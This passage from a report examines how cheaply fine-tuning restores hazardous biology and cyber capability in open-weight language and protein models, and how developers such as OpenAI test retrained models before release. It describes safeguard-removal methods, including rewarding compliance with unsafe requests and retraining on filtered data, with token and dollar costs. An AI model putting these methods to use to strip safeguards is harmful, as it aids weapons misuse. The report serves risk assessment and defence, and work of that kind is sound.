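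A 95% penalty means a 20-fold slowdown, and a 99% penalty means a 100-fold slowdown. SGTM therefore suppressed biology about five times as strongly as the filters, but relearning took no longer than with the strict filter. SGTM made the model slightly worse at general knowledge, and when Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this, SGTM's resistance to relearning was close to that of the weak filter. The method's main advantage over filtering is that it depends less on accurate labels, while an attack takes about as much fine-tuning.

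The attacker used 92 million biology tokens, two thirds as many as the original training data contained. These were mixed with an equal amount of other text, so the attack took about 5% as many tokens as pretraining. For document filtering in the largest *DETER* model, the figure was about 0.0005%. One likely reason is that the Wikipedia model had already trained on articles in the same style, so the attacker could gain little without teaching it biology. The model is so small that the attack would still take only about 14 minutes on one H100 and cost less than a dollar.

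*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) applied a related method to models with up to 5 billion parameters, adding a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, both before and after an attacker retrained the model on the missing subject. But the attacker had only about 500,000 tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect more data to bring partial recovery even in filtered models. The test did not establish how much data or compute full recovery would take.

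### Restoring a filtered protein model

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for openly released biological models. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn by predicting hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence, on data with and without viral proteins. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The widest filter also excluded close relatives of viral proteins and removed 4.8% of the sequences. It made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins.

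The attack trained every weight on about 435,000 viral sequences for 5,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues tested most models every 500 steps, so they report the compute needed for each recovery as a range. The table converts their figures to dollars using the same assumptions as before. An exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations.

| Parameters | Predicting hidden amino acids | Cost | Predicting the effects of mutations | Cost |
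|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1.0–1.5 | under 0.15 exaFLOPs | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs | $16–23 |

Pretraining the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs by the $6ND$ formula, and the recovery that needs the most compute takes 0.25% to 0.42% of that. At the same prices, training the model from scratch would cost about $19,000.

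The figures for hidden amino acids come from the group of proteins that took longest to recover, those of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. An attacker interested in human disease would pay less. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovery took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or $4 to $6, for proteins from pathogens on official biosecurity lists. For proteins from influenza A and other viruses that infect humans, it was complete by the first test and cost no more than $2.

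The attack also did little damage to performance on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the loss on them rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, while the attack closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning and think attacks needing fewer resources plausibly exist.

### Whether larger models cost more to restore

The share of pretraining needed for recovery falls with model size in Rathi and Radford's results but rises in those of Maiwald and colleagues. *DETER* uses the same test as Rathi and Radford, and the number of tokens in it helps explain the disagreement.

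| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens to recover | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-filtered language model, 113 million parameters | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% |
| Document-filtered language model, 1.03 billion parameters | 21 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Protein model, 150 million parameters | 315 billion | 260–390 million | 0.08–0.12% |
| Protein model, 650 million parameters | 315 billion | 920–1,050 million | 0.29–0.33% |
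| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | 315 billion | 790–1,310 million | 0.25–0.42% |

The language models' share fell about twelvefold, mostly because the larger model had nine times as much pretraining data. The number of tokens an attacker needed hardly changed.

In the protein models, the number of tokens itself rose about threefold between 150 million and 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues explain that larger models learn faster during the attack, but filtering sets them back more to begin with. The ranges for the two largest models overlap, so the results don't establish that the increase continues. Each result also comes from a single pretraining run.

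In both cases, recovery takes more total compute in larger models because each token requires more operations. In *DETER*, the compute needed to recover from document filtering rose about sevenfold, even though the number of tokens fell slightly.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of recovery could become a substantial obstacle with much larger models. If recovery still took about a billion tokens, the cost would grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and restoring a protein model 100 times larger than their largest would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. That would deter some individuals but few organizations. If the number of tokens also grew with model size, the cost would rise faster.

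### Access to data as the remaining barrier

O'Brien and colleagues argue from their own result that almost anyone can afford computing costs this low, so any lasting protection has to come from the difficulty of obtaining the data. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost, but good training text may be hard to find. They note that WMDP cost its developers over $200,000 and suggest that an attacker's dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars. That would be hundreds of times the computing cost of their attack.

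This estimate could be too high. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the attack used scientific papers that already existed. Software can also do much of the selection, because the filters developers use to remove hazardous documents can help an attacker find them. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed but published their filtering code and the training data for the unfiltered model.

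O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search flagged 8.4% of documents, and Shilov and colleagues note that only 44% of what it flags is relevant. If the relevant documents are of average length, an attacker could find 152 million distinct relevant tokens, as many as the attack used, by searching about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining data. But O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether web pages found this way would teach a model as much as the papers selected for the attack.

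O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous information to be harder to assemble than WMDP, a fairly harmless substitute for it. An attacker without training in biology might not recognize the right papers. But filtering only matters if the hazardous text was common enough to be in the pretraining data, and an attacker can often find text that common too. An attacker who has the right documents can also skip fine-tuning and give them to the model with each question.

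Maiwald and colleagues see some promise in controlling access to data, even though most viral protein sequences are already public, because their models needed sequences from a virus family to predict its proteins well. An attacker without those sequences can still recover part of the lost ability. Training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral measurements.

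## What developers test before release, and which attacker they assume

Most of the attacks priced so far cost less than $100 in computing. A developer who accepts that someone will pay this can instead measure how dangerous the model becomes after an attacker retrains it. To do this, the developer retrains the model before release, with a generous budget, and compares the result with models that people can already use.

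Both approaches concern the same relationship. Let $R(\theta, b)$ be the highest score on a test of dangerous skills that an attacker with budget $b$ can get from the released weights $\theta$. A cost guarantee fixes a score $r$ and bounds the smallest budget that reaches it:

$$\text{recovery cost} = \min\{\,b : R(\theta, b) \ge r\,\}.$$

A worst-case capability test fixes the budget and estimates the score. What the release adds, often called its marginal risk, then depends on

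$$R(\theta, b) - \max_{\theta'} R(\theta', b),$$

where $\theta'$ runs through the models already available. If the difference is small, publishing the weights may be acceptable even though the safeguards are cheap to remove.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who cannot train a comparable model from scratch but has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars.

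The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the attempts that score well. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They also tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden code.

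OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so it used o3 as the main comparison. The biology tests also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
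|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge | one point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long questions on biological threats | lower | no clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | lower | clearly higher |
| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | about equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
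| Professional hacking challenges | lower | not tested |
| Simulated computer networks, no hints | both 0% | not tested |

The released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them, while the retrained model beat the approximate score of human experts. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite extra training on that skill. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and training with the browser. Since refusals are usually cheap to remove, an attacker with far less than $1 million could probably get much of this improvement.

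The cybersecurity training barely helped. The original model had never refused these tasks, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

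OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### How far the result reaches

The test does not show how large a budget an attacker needs to reach a given level of harm. It also gives only a lower bound on $R(\theta, b)$, because a better attack with the same budget might score higher. A developer's own attack can therefore show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the measured result, although *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests as giving tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour.

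Wallace and colleagues name several ways an attacker could do better, including larger and more varied training data, better software around the model, and further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They have some evidence that the last would not help. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

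The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers retrained gpt-oss but left the other models close to their released state.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method. METR examined whether malicious fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, but did not judge the merits of releasing the weights.

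The result also becomes outdated, because $R(\theta, b)$ rises as attackers get better training methods, data and software, even though the weights of gpt-oss stay the same. OpenAI used its most effective internal techniques, so its estimate had some margin over what outsiders could do in 2025. That margin shrinks as similar techniques spread.

The models used for comparison also improve, so the marginal risk of each new release can stay small while the absolute risk grows. If ten successive models each score three points above the previous best, the last is 30 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk too.

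Open models have already become much better at hacking. In OpenAI's test, neither gpt-oss nor o3 got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes for AI testing examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI planned to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The two tests used different networks, and the simulated company had no active defenders. The institutes did not report retraining Kimi K3. Its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the attacks, so an attacker would have had little to remove.

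If a retrained model exceeds the danger threshold, a developer who still wants to publish it needs reason to think that such retraining would take an attacker a lot of compute, data or training steps. Wallace and colleagues consider it possible that even small open models will reach the High level. They say developers would then need approaches such as training methods that make models resist fine-tuning.

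### Tests of later models

Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported a test in which the developer tampered with the model, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. They caution that developers may have done unreported work.

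Thinking Machines released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026 after a narrower test. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions of Inkling fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and remained comparable to existing open models. The company does not report training these versions to get better at those tasks, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also does not state an assumed attacker budget or how much training removed the refusals, so the test gives no estimate of the resources an attacker would need to remove them.

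Other developers have changed how they release weights. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, a model approved for online use needs separate approval before its weights become public. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. This comparison tests marginal risk, and a model could pass it even if its safeguards took almost no effort to remove.

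### Which budget to assume

Researchers disagree about how large the assumed budget should be. In an online discussion of RepNoise, one critic pointed out that a single pass over 10,000 examples is tiny compared with pretraining. The critic would assume a budget of at least $1 million for an open-source community that wants to unlock a model. For a state or a large terrorist group, the critic would assume 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch, and saw no promising way to make fine-tuning that expensive.

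How demanding these two standards are depends on the model:

| From-scratch cost | 1% to 10% of it | $1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| $75,000 (the filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues) | $750 to $7,500 | over 100%, so unattainable |
| $10 million (Evo 2) | $100,000 to $1 million | 10% |
| $1 billion (invented example) | $10 million to $100 million | 0.1% |

No experiment described so far has shown a defence meeting either standard on a model with billions of parameters. The attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model and on the largest protein model each used less than 0.5% of the pretraining compute, with only partial success against the filtered model.

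One RepNoise author conceded that the paper's attacks were small and that defences like RepNoise would not stop groups able to train a model from scratch, but argued that they are still worth having against anyone with less money. They could matter more if future models cost billions of dollars and governments can trace large training runs, because attackers could then no longer avoid the defences by secretly training a new model.

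For this to work, breaking the defence must also take enough compute to be noticed. If authorities could detect any run that uses more than 10% of the compute used to train the original model, they would catch an attack that takes 20%, but not one that takes 0.4%.

A defence that fails against an attacker with a million dollars to spend may still reduce casual misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but identifies highly motivated actors as a concern. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single computing node, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the model developer's. They advise model developers to plan for the last group, because it can publish an altered model for everyone else to use.

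Developers' safety policies seldom specify an attacker's budget. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' policies as of April 2026. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attackers in the two areas Zhang examined, hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Others used terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. Only Magic specified a sum of money, describing a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science student, three months and $1 million of compute. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers, including MiniMax and DeepSeek, had largely not published such descriptions.

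A test result is hard to interpret unless testers define the attacker. Zhang asks, for example, whether testers should count a model as successful if it solves a task once in five attempts or once in a hundred. The answer depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

### Expertise as a cost

An attacker also needs to know how to train a model. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models have some protection because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and technical skill.

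The chip time for fine-tuning Inkling may be cheap. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token. At the utilization and price assumed earlier, training it on 305 million tokens, as in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, would take about 62 chip-hours and cost around $250. The practical difficulty is fitting the model into memory. Running the full-precision version takes 16 H200 chips, and updating every weight takes even more memory. Coordinating so many chips probably also lowers utilization, which would raise the cost.

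AI assistants may take over this kind of engineering, as the blog post on biological misuse discussed earlier predicts. The post points out that the AI industry is explicitly trying to automate AI research, and an attacker needs only a small part of that ability.

Attackers may also lack knowledge of the subject, which is a separate barrier from engineering skill. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Better AI assistants may weaken this barrier too, but a model that can run a training job can't necessarily judge which biological data are correct and useful. Developers who assume that attackers lack expertise should therefore specify the missing engineering skill and subject knowledge separately. They also need to recheck both assumptions as assistants improve, because they can't strengthen the safeguard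 in copies that people have already downloaded.

### Training cost and the cost of misuse

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some safeguards fail without any training, so an attacker may be able to misuse a model with fewer resources than the minimum needed to fine-tune it.

Misuse can also cost far more than training. Someone planning a biological attack would have to pay for laboratory work, and a group that can afford this may not be deterred by another $10,000 for computing. That $10,000 is a larger obstacle to someone who wants a model to write fraudulent messages, because they have little else to pay for.

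### What developers should measure and disclose

Casper and colleagues want developers to tamper with their own models before release, using a wide range of methods, and to report openly how they did it. They note that researchers measure attacks in tokens, steps, compute and effort, and that existing test suites don't fully account for these differences. They also say data filters are hard to compare because model documentation often omits how much text the developer removed and how much compute the filtering took.

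Tse and colleagues say developers must run worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning before an open-weight release, and want auditors to have full access to the weights. They say developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release. They recommend the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best closed ones, and standardized tests and shared safety guidance for models at about the same level. Under their framework, a developer should restrict access or widen it in stages if the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, and suspend the release if the model crosses a red line. The framework sets no minimum for the resources an attacker would need to recover harmful behavior, and no standard attack budget for the tests.

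Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they assume before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time. This would make it harder for developers to choose a weak attacker after seeing the results.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a form for developers to publish with the weights. It has fields for known failures, gaps in testing and the origin of the safety training, and a box to tick if the developer assumes that users will fine-tune the model. Readers could not learn from a ticked box alone how much fine-tuning the safeguards can withstand.

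A developer who has run a worst-case test already has most of the figures for estimating the resources an attacker would need. The training records contain the number of steps, tokens and chip-hours after which the refusals disappeared or the dangerous skills reached a given level. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their training procedure, to avoid helping attackers. But publishing the total chip-hours would reveal little about the procedure, and would give outsiders an upper limit on the compute needed to attack a model that people actually download.
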